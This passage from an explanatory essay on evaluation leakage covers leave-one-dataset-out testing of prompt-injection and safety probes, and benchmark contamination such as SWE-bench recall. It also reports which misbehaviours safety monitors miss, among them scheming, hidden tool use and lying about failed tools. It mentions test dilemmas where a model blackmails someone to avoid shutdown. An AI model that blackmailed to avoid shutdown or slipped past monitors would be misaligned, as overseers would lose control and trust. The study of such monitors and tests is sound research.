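| Five-fold cross-validation on all the data | 0.996 |
| Official test splits of six datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

In cross-validation, a random benign prompt outranks a random malicious one 0.4% of the time. When the entire dataset is held out of training, this rises to 8.8%.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts. By the formula above, a classifier that recognised only the source of each prompt would be right on 90% of this collection. If it scored each prompt by its source's share of malicious prompts, it would have an AUC of 0.97. The near-perfect cross-validation result is therefore only slightly better than a classifier could get from the source alone.

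Recognising the source can't be the whole explanation, though. Fomin compared accuracy on the six official test splits with accuracy when the whole dataset was left out.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy on its test split | Accuracy when left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
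| enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The largest gap is on a dataset with equal numbers of malicious and benign prompts, so knowing that a prompt came from this dataset does not help classify it. The probe must have learned a difference between the two classes that holds in that dataset but not in the others. The difference could be in the format of the prompts or in what the annotators counted as malicious. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset, so small gaps mean little.

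Some of the 8.4-point gap in AUC may come from shifts in scores between probes, the problem that also stops thresholds from transferring. A dataset with only one class has no AUC, so Fomin pooled the scores from all 17 rounds, each of which used a differently trained probe. If one probe's scores run higher than another's, the pooled AUC falls even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. In contrast, the gap looks smaller because 10.5% of the collection consists of exact duplicates across datasets, all benign, so some prompts in a "left-out" dataset were also in the training data.

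The gap appeared in all four language models in the main comparison.

| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row would give 16.9.) These gaps may be too small, because the scores on left-out datasets have a selection bias. Fomin fitted each probe without the dataset it was tested on, but used leave-one-dataset-out accuracy across all the datasets to choose the layer and text position from which each model's activations were read. For Llama the bias is probably slight, since Fomin reports the final layer as a default, with an accuracy of 81.8%, although another layer reached 82.3%. The size of the bias is unknown for the other three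 models.

Nesting removes this bias. *Does Data Complexity Predict Quantum Advantage?* (2025) uses 27 datasets and chooses hyperparameters with a second leave-one-dataset-out loop over the 26 that remain in each round. For Fomin's 17 datasets and the seven settings tried on Llama, the inner loops would take 17 × 16 × 7 = 1,904 fits, which is feasible for logistic regression but not for most fine-tuned language models.

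The results also vary widely around the average. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the prompt injections in one left-out dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. On HarmBench, the Llama probe caught 42.8%.

### Recognising the source, and the repairs that failed

Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. A probe could therefore use information about a prompt's source.

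Whether a probe does use it is harder to establish. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight w_j in a probe trained on everything with its weight when dataset i was left out, and took the worst case:

r_j = min over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

A value near 1 means that the feature's weight doesn't depend on any one dataset. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) had a value below 0.5, and one kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was missing. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and the share would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Switching off the 14 features changed the pooled AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

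Seven attempts to repair the probe had little effect.

| Repair | Change in left-out accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Switching off 22 source-dependent features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balancing the classes within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
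| Giving all datasets equal weight | −1.0 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |

The most informative result is in the last row. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the dataset must also have helped the probe to recognise malicious prompts. This overlap is unsurprising in a collection where the source so often determines the label. Fomin didn't tune the repairs exhaustively, so a better one may exist, but more varied data, with both classes from every source, seems to me more promising than cleverer training on the same data.

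### Choosing a version for an unseen dataset

A developer who wants the version of a model that will do best on unseen datasets can't rely on the highest validation score, because the validation examples come from seen datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared three ways of choosing a model. Their test bed, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all the domains but one and tested on the remaining one.

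| Method | Choose the version with the highest accuracy on | Assumption | Ordinary training, average accuracy | IRM on Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Validation examples from the training domains | The new domain resembles the training domains | 67.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | Training domains left out in turn, then retrain on all of them | All the domains are draws from one population of domains | 63.8% | 36.3% |
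| Test-domain validation | Validation examples from the new domain | Labelled examples from the new domain are available | 68.9% | 70.2% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method meant to ignore cues whose link to the label changes between domains. Colored MNIST is a set of digit images built to contain such a cue. The last column shows IRM's accuracy on Colored MNIST, which ranges from 36.3% to 70.2% depending only on the rule for choosing among 20 trained versions.

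A model version chosen using labels from the new domain can't support a claim about a domain for which nobody has labels, because the new domain was seen in selection. If those labels can be used for selection, there is also no obvious reason not to train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed each method 20 evaluations on the new domain and ruled out early stopping, but they still don't consider the result a valid benchmark. They report it to show how much a better selection rule might improve performance.

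Choosing settings on the held-out domain can also reverse a comparison. With validation data from the training domains, IRM averaged 66.0% over the seven collections and ordinary training averaged 67.0%. With validation data from the test domain, IRM averaged 69.2% and ordinary training 68.9%. A researcher who tuned IRM on the test domain but ordinary training on the training domains would have reported a 2.2-point lead for IRM.

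In Fomin's results for Llama, the best single setting had an accuracy of 82.3% over the left-out datasets. Picking the best of the seven settings separately for each dataset would have raised that to 85.1% without improving any probe.

Leave-one-domain-out did worse than training-domain validation, even though it imitates the real problem. Most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST. Over the other six collections, ordinary training scored 69.5% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) also uses training-domain validation, to avoid leakage, but describes it as possibly not the best guide and the choice of a rule as an open problem.

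Some evidence from safety probes suggests that the method that scores best on seen datasets may not score best on held-out ones. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) compares several kinds of probe on seven safety benchmarks and nine language models. One simple kind uses only the direction between the average activations of the two classes. On seen benchmarks, it did worse than the best single-layer probe for every language model, so a developer choosing by validation score would have discarded it. When the test benchmark was held out of training, it had an AUC of 0.889 against 0.842 for the single-layer probe, and did better in 46 of 63 comparisons.

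In the running example, the developer can use the 500 validation examples to shortlist recipes, then compare the shortlisted recipes by leaving out each of the six datasets in turn. Neither step uses the two further datasets.

### Whole task groups: FLAN and T0

In 2021, two groups fine-tuned language models on many tasks phrased as instructions and had to decide which datasets counted as unseen. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by type of task. They counted a dataset as unseen only if their model, FLAN, had not trained on any dataset from its cluster. For example, to test whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another, they removed every dataset for that task from training, along with the paraphrase datasets because the tasks are so similar. They therefore had to fine-tune a separate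 model for each cluster they tested.

FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no worked examples in the prompt. FLAN had not been fine-tuned on these datasets, but for this comparison Wei and colleagues used each dataset's development examples to choose the instruction wording that scored best.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) introduced T0, a model fine-tuned with four groups of tasks held out. The checkpoint was chosen using only the validation splits of the training datasets, and the reported score was the median across all prompt wordings instead of the best one. The pretraining text was also checked for leaked examples of the held-out tasks. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters.

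Both holdouts depend on how researchers draw the boundaries between tasks. The T0 paper acknowledges that these categories are fuzzy, and it held out sentence completion partly because that task might be too similar to another held-out task.

### Monitors and unfamiliar failures

For a safety classifier, the equivalent of a new task is a kind of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. Testing for this is difficult because existing classifiers have already trained on large safety datasets. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own monitors on 85,164 conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure. They had a language model search samples of the training data for those failures. It usually found matches in under 1% of conversations, and most of these were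 false positives.

They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind. The table gives the results for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. The last column adds two anomaly detectors. One measures how surprising a conversation's text is, and the other measures how far its activations lie from those of safe training conversations.

| Kind of failure | Caught by the monitor | Caught with both anomaly detectors |
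|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% and 45.7%, which include the familiar conversations in the first row. The averages over only the seven unfamiliar kinds are 31.3% and 39.2%.

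The anomaly detectors help, but they react to anything unusual, and the combined monitor flagged 97.8% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the training data of a version with only the activation detector cut its rate from 98.4% to 7.6%. This fix takes little data, but the developer has to know in advance which unusual but harmless inputs to expect.

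Feng and colleagues tested whether training on more kinds of failure helps a monitor recognise new ones. They added six of the seven kinds to the training data and tested the monitor on the seventh. A gain could arise just because one of the six resembles the seventh, so they compared the result with all the failures caught by six separate monitors, each trained with one of the six kinds added. Training on all six together was clearly better for hidden tool use and scheming, but made little difference for most of the others.

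The monitors hadn't seen the failures in their own training, though Gemma may have seen them in pretraining. Feng and colleagues argue that a monitor learns what counts as misbehaviour mainly in later training. The low scores fit that view, since whatever Gemma had read about insecure code didn't help the monitor flag any.

### Training on cases like the test

A dataset can also influence training without being copied, if a developer writes new training examples of the same kind. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured this effect on a test built from fictional dilemmas, in which a model working on its own could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. Before this fine-tuning, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases.

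| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None of these | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that avoid misbehaving | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, scaled up | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two rows do equally well on this test, but training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in an older version of the audit. Training on near-copies of the test dilemmas had made the test a poor guide to the model's general behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides a problem without removing much of it.

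The advice data look quite unlike the test because the user, not the model, faces the dilemma, so the low rate is better evidence of a general change. However, Anthropic's team compared many training sets by their scores on the test, so it played a part in the method's design even for the advice data. Selection bias could account for one or two percentage points but could hardly explain a fall from 22% to 1%, and the audit is further evidence that the change is real. Both models in the study finished pretraining before the test was published, so the test could not have been in their pretraining data.

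OpenAI makes the same distinction in its experiments on training models to be truthful and open to correction. It reports results on new scenarios of the kind used in training separately from results on independent evaluations with different subjects, tasks and grading methods, and treats the independent evaluations as more important.

### A new dataset or another task

A low score on an unseen dataset may not mean that the classifier has failed, because the dataset's makers may have defined "harmful" differently from the definition the classifier was trained on.

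Leaving out a whole category of datasets can lower a probe's performance much more than leaving out a single dataset. When Fomin left out one dataset of harmful requests at a time, the probe caught 71.1% of the harmful requests, but it caught only 44.6% when both such datasets were left out. For jailbreaks, the figures were 70.8% and 69.8%. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found a sharper drop with a probe that detects both regulatory breaches and unsafe content. Its average AUC over 11 datasets was 0.849 when they fitted it on the dataset being tested and 0.728 when they left that dataset out. AUC was 0.55 when they left out all the safety datasets and 0.48 when they left out all the regulatory ones, about the same as guessing.

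The comparison includes a control, a probe of the same kind fitted on the new dataset. If that probe does well, this kind of probe can do the task and the loss comes from transfer. AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.549 on a dataset of legal questions but stayed at 0.917 on medical questions. The control can't show whether two datasets define harm differently, because a probe fitted on the new labels learns the new definition.

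The metric can also create a false drop, because F1 depends on the share of positive cases. A classifier that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is that share, so its F1 is 0.67 at p = 50% and 0.18 at p = 10%. Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Fold* that changing only how people were assigned to folds of one facial-expression dataset moved F1 by about ±0.065, and AUC by about half as much. They recommend leave-one-dataset-out evaluation as more stable. It removes the variation from fold assignment, but their five datasets are still a very small sample of datasets.

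In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) evaluated protectai-v2, a widely used prompt-injection detector, on two sets. Its F1 was 1.000 on 50 prompts that they had generated with a language model, and which they acknowledge may reproduce publicly known attacks. On JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 requests, half of them harmful, its F1 was 0.000. They conclude that the detector had memorised public data and failed to generalise.

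A change of task explains the zero better. The harmful half of JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests for harmful content, with no injected instructions to detect. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it flagged none of the harmful requests, 73.6% of jailbreaks and every attempt to extract a secret password. A detector that had only memorised its training data could produce that pattern if the data included the password dataset, so memorisation remains possible, but the zero isn't evidence for it.

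The detector also did poorly on part of its own task, catching only 8% of the injections hidden in emails, documents and tool outputs. This is a real failure to generalise, and the headline comparison doesn't measure it.

The F1 of 0.000 is also odd because Neves and colleagues present it as the highest over a range of thresholds. Half the requests in the set are harmful, so a threshold low enough to flag every request would give an F1 of 0.667. The range must not have included a threshold that low. The detector's AUC of 0.600 is a fairer summary, since it shows that the detector ranks harmful requests only slightly above benign ones. GuardNet's own F1 of 0.714 on this set is barely better than the 0.667 from flagging everything, and it comes from a threshold chosen on the same set.

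The developer in the running example can check whether the task has changed. After freezing the classifier, the developer takes 100 requests from each further dataset and relabels them by the rules used for the training data, without seeing the original labels. If the two sets of labels agree on only 80 requests, even a classifier that followed the training rules perfectly would score about 80% on that dataset. A score of 78% would then be good, but if the labels agreed on 98 requests, the same score would suggest that the classifier had failed to transfer.

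## How test items enter training data and how much they raise scores

The developer in the running example kept the two further datasets out of fine-tuning, but the classifier is built on a language model that somebody else trained, and that model's training text may include both datasets. A test is contaminated when the training data contain its items or close versions of them, and the model's score can then exceed its accuracy on new items. Contamination differs from most of the leaks described so far because the person running the test usually didn't cause it and often can't inspect the training data.

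### Routes into the data

The most familiar way for test items to enter training data is through the web. Test makers publish their items for others to use, and copies spread to code repositories, papers and forum posts, which developers collect for pretraining. Some tests are also built from web content. If a coding benchmark takes its tasks from the history of public software projects, deleting every copy of the benchmark still leaves the solutions in the training data.

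Test items can also enter training data more directly, through public fine-tuning mixtures, because their makers combine many smaller datasets and may not know where every example came from. The developers of Olmo 3, a family of language models with public training data, report a score on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. But *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) found exact copies of 70% of the ZebraLogic test items in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

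A team can also leak test items into its own training data. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 175 of 450 logic test items (38.9%) shared a 13-gram, a run of 13 consecutive words or tokens, with the training data. Both came from the same pool of puzzles. The researchers' script checked the other sources but skipped this pool because they assumed it was used only for evaluation. Removing the shared items changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the model version.

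Test items can also enter training data when a language model writes the training examples. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* examines whether a student model trained on a contaminated teacher's outputs inherits the teacher's inflated score. It concludes that distillation mostly removes the contamination, though some remains on a few benchmarks, chiefly those with a large gap between training and test data. The risk is more direct if the model writes out the test prompts, as seems to have happened with a well-known set of preference data.

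### The Skywork preference data

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. In September 2024, the Skywork team released 80,000 preference pairs, and some of the top models on RewardBench were trained on them.

Nathan Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, compared the prompts in MagPie and RewardBench and counted any shared run of 7 to 13 words as a match. The counts in his note, *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, add up to 673 matches, including 233 in mathematics, 297 in code and 65 in requests that a model should refuse. Each of six programming languages accounts for 44 to 53 of the code matches, so these are probably about 50 problems that RewardBench repeats in every language.

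The overlap came from Magpie data. The Magpie method gives a chat model, in this case Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, only the markup that precedes a user's message, and the model generates a plausible message. Lambert thinks Meta had probably trained the model on some of the overlapping prompts, though he says the origin of each one needs more work. Some RewardBench prompts had come from popular training sets such as Alpaca, so training data may also have leaked into the test.

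Lambert's script compared only prompts, so a match shows that a reward model was trained on the same prompt, but not that its training data included the same two responses or which one was better. His note doesn't measure how much the overlap raised any model's score.

The Skywork team then released a second version of the data without the examples that shared long runs of words with RewardBench, and RewardBench's leaderboard now flags models known to have trained on the first version. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), Zhilin Wang points out that such cleaning misses paraphrases and can miss multiple-choice questions whose options have been shuffled or labelled "a." instead of "A)".

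Wang also tested a later Skywork model, whose training data are not public, on 154 knowledge questions from another benchmark, JudgeBench. These questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times. Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters, a change that shouldn't affect which response is right. The model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, while four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The model led its closest sibling by 5.8 points before the change and trailed it by 3.2 afterwards.

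Wang describes this as possible but not definite evidence of training on the benchmark. The model evidently depended on the format of the questions, but it could have learned this from the test items or from other data in the same format.

### A test set labelled "train"

Soofi S is an open German and English language model that a German consortium released in July 2026. Late in pretraining, the developers added a dataset meant to contain paraphrases, in both languages, of the training splits of 25 benchmarks. It made up about 0.05% of the data for that phase. Soon after the release, outside readers of the published data noticed that the dataset also contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, including the GPQA-Diamond subset.

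Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* how GPQA's test questions entered the training data. GPQA has no training split, and its makers published the whole test as a single file. The hosting site labels such a file "train" by default, and the consortium's software selected files by that label. A full check found the same error with TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, three benchmarks the team had not used in its evaluation.

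The developers had tracked benchmark scores throughout this phase and noticed nothing unusual. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%. Scores also rose by 18.3 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Some of the 11-point rise on GPQA-Diamond was presumably real learning, but finding out how much would require training the model again on clean data.

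Comparing Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, gives a better hint. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led by 9.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, but by only 1.1 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and it trailed by 0.2 on the harder MMLU-Pro. This isn't proof either, because Soofi S also led by 15.4 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

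Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from all their results, recomputed the averages for all 16 models in the comparison, and published a corrected dataset. Their software now checks each benchmark against a list of its true training splits, which addresses the cause of the error. They also screen the final training data for n-gram overlap with their tests. That screen would have been a weak defence on its own, because the leaked questions were paraphrased and half of them were translated.

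Even the corrected dataset still contains paraphrased training splits of other benchmarks. That is legitimate, but it makes them seen datasets.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains that the company stopped reporting scores on it because many of the hidden tests are faulty, which lowers scores, and because contamination raises them.

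OpenAI looked for faulty tests in the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious problems in 82 tasks (59.4%).

| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | A new function must have one particular name |
| Tests check for work that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | The tests cover three faults and the description only one |
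| Other | 5.1% | – |

Since OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model found hard, the rate among the other 362 is probably much lower. But 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If a model without inside knowledge could solve none of them, it could score at most 83.6%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%.

The faulty tests also helped reveal the contamination. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 points of its score. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included that parameter and roughly which release of the software introduced it, information that appears in the project's public release notes.

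OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that could only have come from training. Each model reproduced the original human fix or exact task details for at least some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identifier.

This is strong evidence that all three models had trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model recalled. GPT-5 could also see the correct fix while asking the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

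OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the same method detected fewer and milder cases there. Frontier models' pass rate on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% over eight months, and OpenAI has since audited this benchmark for faults too.

### Copies of a test in pretraining

These cases show that contamination happens, but its effect on scores is hard to measure afterwards. Researchers can measure it by training models from scratch and deliberately adding test items to the training data.

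In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. MATH has 5,000 competition problems, which together with their solutions contain about 1.4 million tokens (word pieces). Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that an influential study of the Chinchilla model found to be the best use of a fixed computing budget.

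Models trained on up to 10 copies of the test problems solved almost no more of them than models trained on none. At around 100 copies, accuracy jumped to near its maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, accuracy fell back to at most 0.04%, so the models had memorised the solutions. Models this small can't solve competition problems in any case, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a more capable model would learn something general from the same exposure.

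The loss on the test solutions, which measures how improbable the correct text is under the model, responded to far fewer copies than accuracy did. The researchers fitted a curve to the loss of clean models of different sizes and extrapolated it to unlimited computing power, which gave an estimated minimum of 3.594. Almost all the contaminated models, including those with a single copy, had a lower loss than this. The minimum is uncertain because the extrapolation rests on five small models, but one copy clearly made the solutions more probable without making the models able to write them out.

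A short calculation shows why writing out a solution is so much harder. Let L_t be the loss on token t of a solution, given all the correct tokens before it. The chance of producing the whole solution of T tokens by random sampling is

P = exp(−Σ L_t), where L_t ≈ E + A/t^α

Here E, A and α are constants that depend on the model and the number of copies. If E is 0.01, that term alone limits the chance to 37% for a 100-token solution and 1.8% for a 400-token one. With enough copies, E is close to zero and α is above 1. The sum then stays finite for solutions of any length, so the model can recite even long ones.

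Sampling temperature also affects how much contamination raises scores. Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 halved accuracy in models trained on few copies of the test items, but cut it by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models, since one wrong token can disrupt the recitation of a memorized answer.

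Fine-tuning on the MATH training split lowered the test loss for models whose training data had fewer than 10 copies of the test set and raised it for models with more. A check on problems with changed numbers suggests that the contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions. A drop in test score after fine-tuning can therefore be a sign that the effect of contamination is fading.

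### When the effect fades

Far fewer copies are enough to raise scores on multiple-choice tests, because the model only has to assign the right option a slightly higher probability than the others. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks and added different subsets to the training text 4, 12, 36 or 144 times. They kept another 10,000 questions out of the training text. They also removed near-duplicates, which they had found in all the benchmarks.

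The table gives accuracy for models trained on the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four copies of 10,000 questions made up about 0.013% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text and raised its accuracy by more than 15 points. Ten copies of MATH made up 0.2% of the training text for Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model but barely raised its accuracy. The models and questions differ, but the comparison suggests that a test's format strongly affects how much contamination inflates its score.

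More training on other text reduced the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies of each test question raised accuracy by 18 points when the model trained on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. At 15 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the difference was within the margin of error. In another run, the researchers added the questions only during the second Chinchilla-sized stretch of training. After five more stretches of clean text, accuracy was not measurably higher even on questions the model had seen 144 times.

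Bordt and colleagues found similar forgetting in a larger model, OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. They took a partly trained version and trained it on benchmark questions four times, which raised accuracy by 17 points on average. After they continued normal training for 13% of the remaining run, the gain had shrunk by 87%, to about 2 points.

These results seem to conflict with those of Schaeffer and colleagues, where a single copy visibly lowered the loss. Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a reconciliation in *The Contamination Paradox*. On their account, what a model memorises depends on its capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and on its incentive, meaning how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss. The incentive depends on the dose, the share of the training text that comes from the test. With R copies of a test of b tokens in a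 training text of D tokens, the dose is

d = R · b/D

If the number of copies of a test item stays fixed, training on 15 times as much text cuts their share of the training data to a fifteenth. Under the Chinchilla ratio, a larger model is also trained on more text, so its greater capacity raises the gain from those copies while the extra text lowers it. That fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that the gain from a given number of copies didn't rise steadily with model size under that ratio.

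Test items can be a tiny share of real training data. One copy of MATH in 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3 70B, is about one part in ten million, compared with one part in 5,000 for the 344-million-parameter model. However, *The Contamination Paradox* doesn't show that large models are safe from contamination, because they also have hundreds of times the capacity, and none of these experiments covers such a small share in such a large model.

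Timing matters as well as dose. Bordt and colleagues found that the advantage depended on where in the training run a question appeared, and that models remembered questions best when the questions recurred throughout the run. Forgetting takes much later training on fresh text. Test items in old web pages may be followed by enough of it, but the paraphrased GPQA questions entered Soofi S's training in the last main phase, and items in a fine-tuning mixture arrive even later.

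### Soft contamination

All these experiments used exact copies of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues studied what they call soft contamination, where the training data contain semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test item but different wording. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of basic programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. They found a different program that does the same thing in Olmo 3's training data. It could have been written without copying, since programmers often write such functions.

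The team took 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all its fine-tuning data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and converted the text into vectors that represent its meaning. For each test item, they found the 100 closest training examples and had a language model judge whether any was a duplicate. They checked the method against 190 items that people had labelled. They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9% of items from CodeForces, a collection of competition programming problems. When they looked only at the closest example, the CodeForces figure was 28.4%. Searching the rest of the pretraining text would probably reveal duplicates for more CodeForces items.

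One study fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The MuSR benchmark consists of long reasoning problems such as murder mysteries.

| Benchmark | Trained on | Gain on the half with duplicates in training | Gain on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact copies | About 20 points | About 20 points |
| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | About 20 points | About 20 points |
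| MBPP | Exact copies | 17 points | 2 points |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 9 points | 7 points |

The largest gain in these experiments was 22 points. Training on examples that were only similar to the test items hardly helped. Training on exact copies raised accuracy on both halves of ZebraLogic, but training on semantic duplicates did little, and training on one heavily altered set made the model worse.

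The gains seldom carried over to related benchmarks. Accuracy on True Detective, another set of mysteries, didn't change after training on MuSR. The exception was HumanEval, where scores rose after training on semantic duplicates of MBPP. The researchers suggest that these duplicates were varied enough to teach something more general.

In a more realistic test, the duplicates were a small part of a normal fine-tuning set. Accuracy on MuSR items without duplicates in that set still rose, by 13 to 19 points according to the paper's abstract and by 10 to 11 according to its main text. But the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's actual training data. The largest effects therefore show how much such data could raise a score, but they don't measure any increase in Olmo 3's own score on MuSR.

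### Cheating or narrow learning

Whether such a gain is cheating depends on what the model learned. A gain on items with duplicates in training can have three parts: memory of those items, skill at the benchmark's type of item, and general ability. A gain on items without duplicates includes only the last two, and a gain on a related benchmark reflects roughly general ability alone. For exact copies of MBPP, the difference between the half with duplicates and the half without is 15 points, so most of the gain was memory. For MuSR, that difference is about zero and the related benchmark didn't improve, so nearly the whole gain was skill at MuSR.

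If a model has memorized particular test items, its score is wrong even as an estimate of its accuracy on new items from the same source. Learning to solve one kind of item, such as MuSR problems, doesn't cause this error, because the model would also do better on new problems of that kind. But MuSR has become a seen dataset, and it would be a mistake to keep treating it as unseen.

I would reserve the word "cheating" for developers who knowingly train on test items or hide that they did. Most soft contamination is narrow learning, and some of it is useful. For example, a programmer who wants to flatten a nested list benefits from a model trained on a hundred examples of that task.

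Spiesberger and colleagues argue that recent gains on benchmarks mix real improvement with the growing amount of effective test data in training text. They show that this can happen and that the conditions for it are common in one model's training data, but they don't measure how much of any model's progress it explains. The version titled *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) recommends comparing the gain on the target benchmark with the gain on a related one. This check takes little work, but it can miss the problem if the related benchmark also has duplicates in the training data.

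### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for test items. The standard method looks for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that appear in both, and the main setting is n. Lambert's runs of seven words catch more lightly edited copies than runs of 13, but they also produce more false matches from stock phrases.

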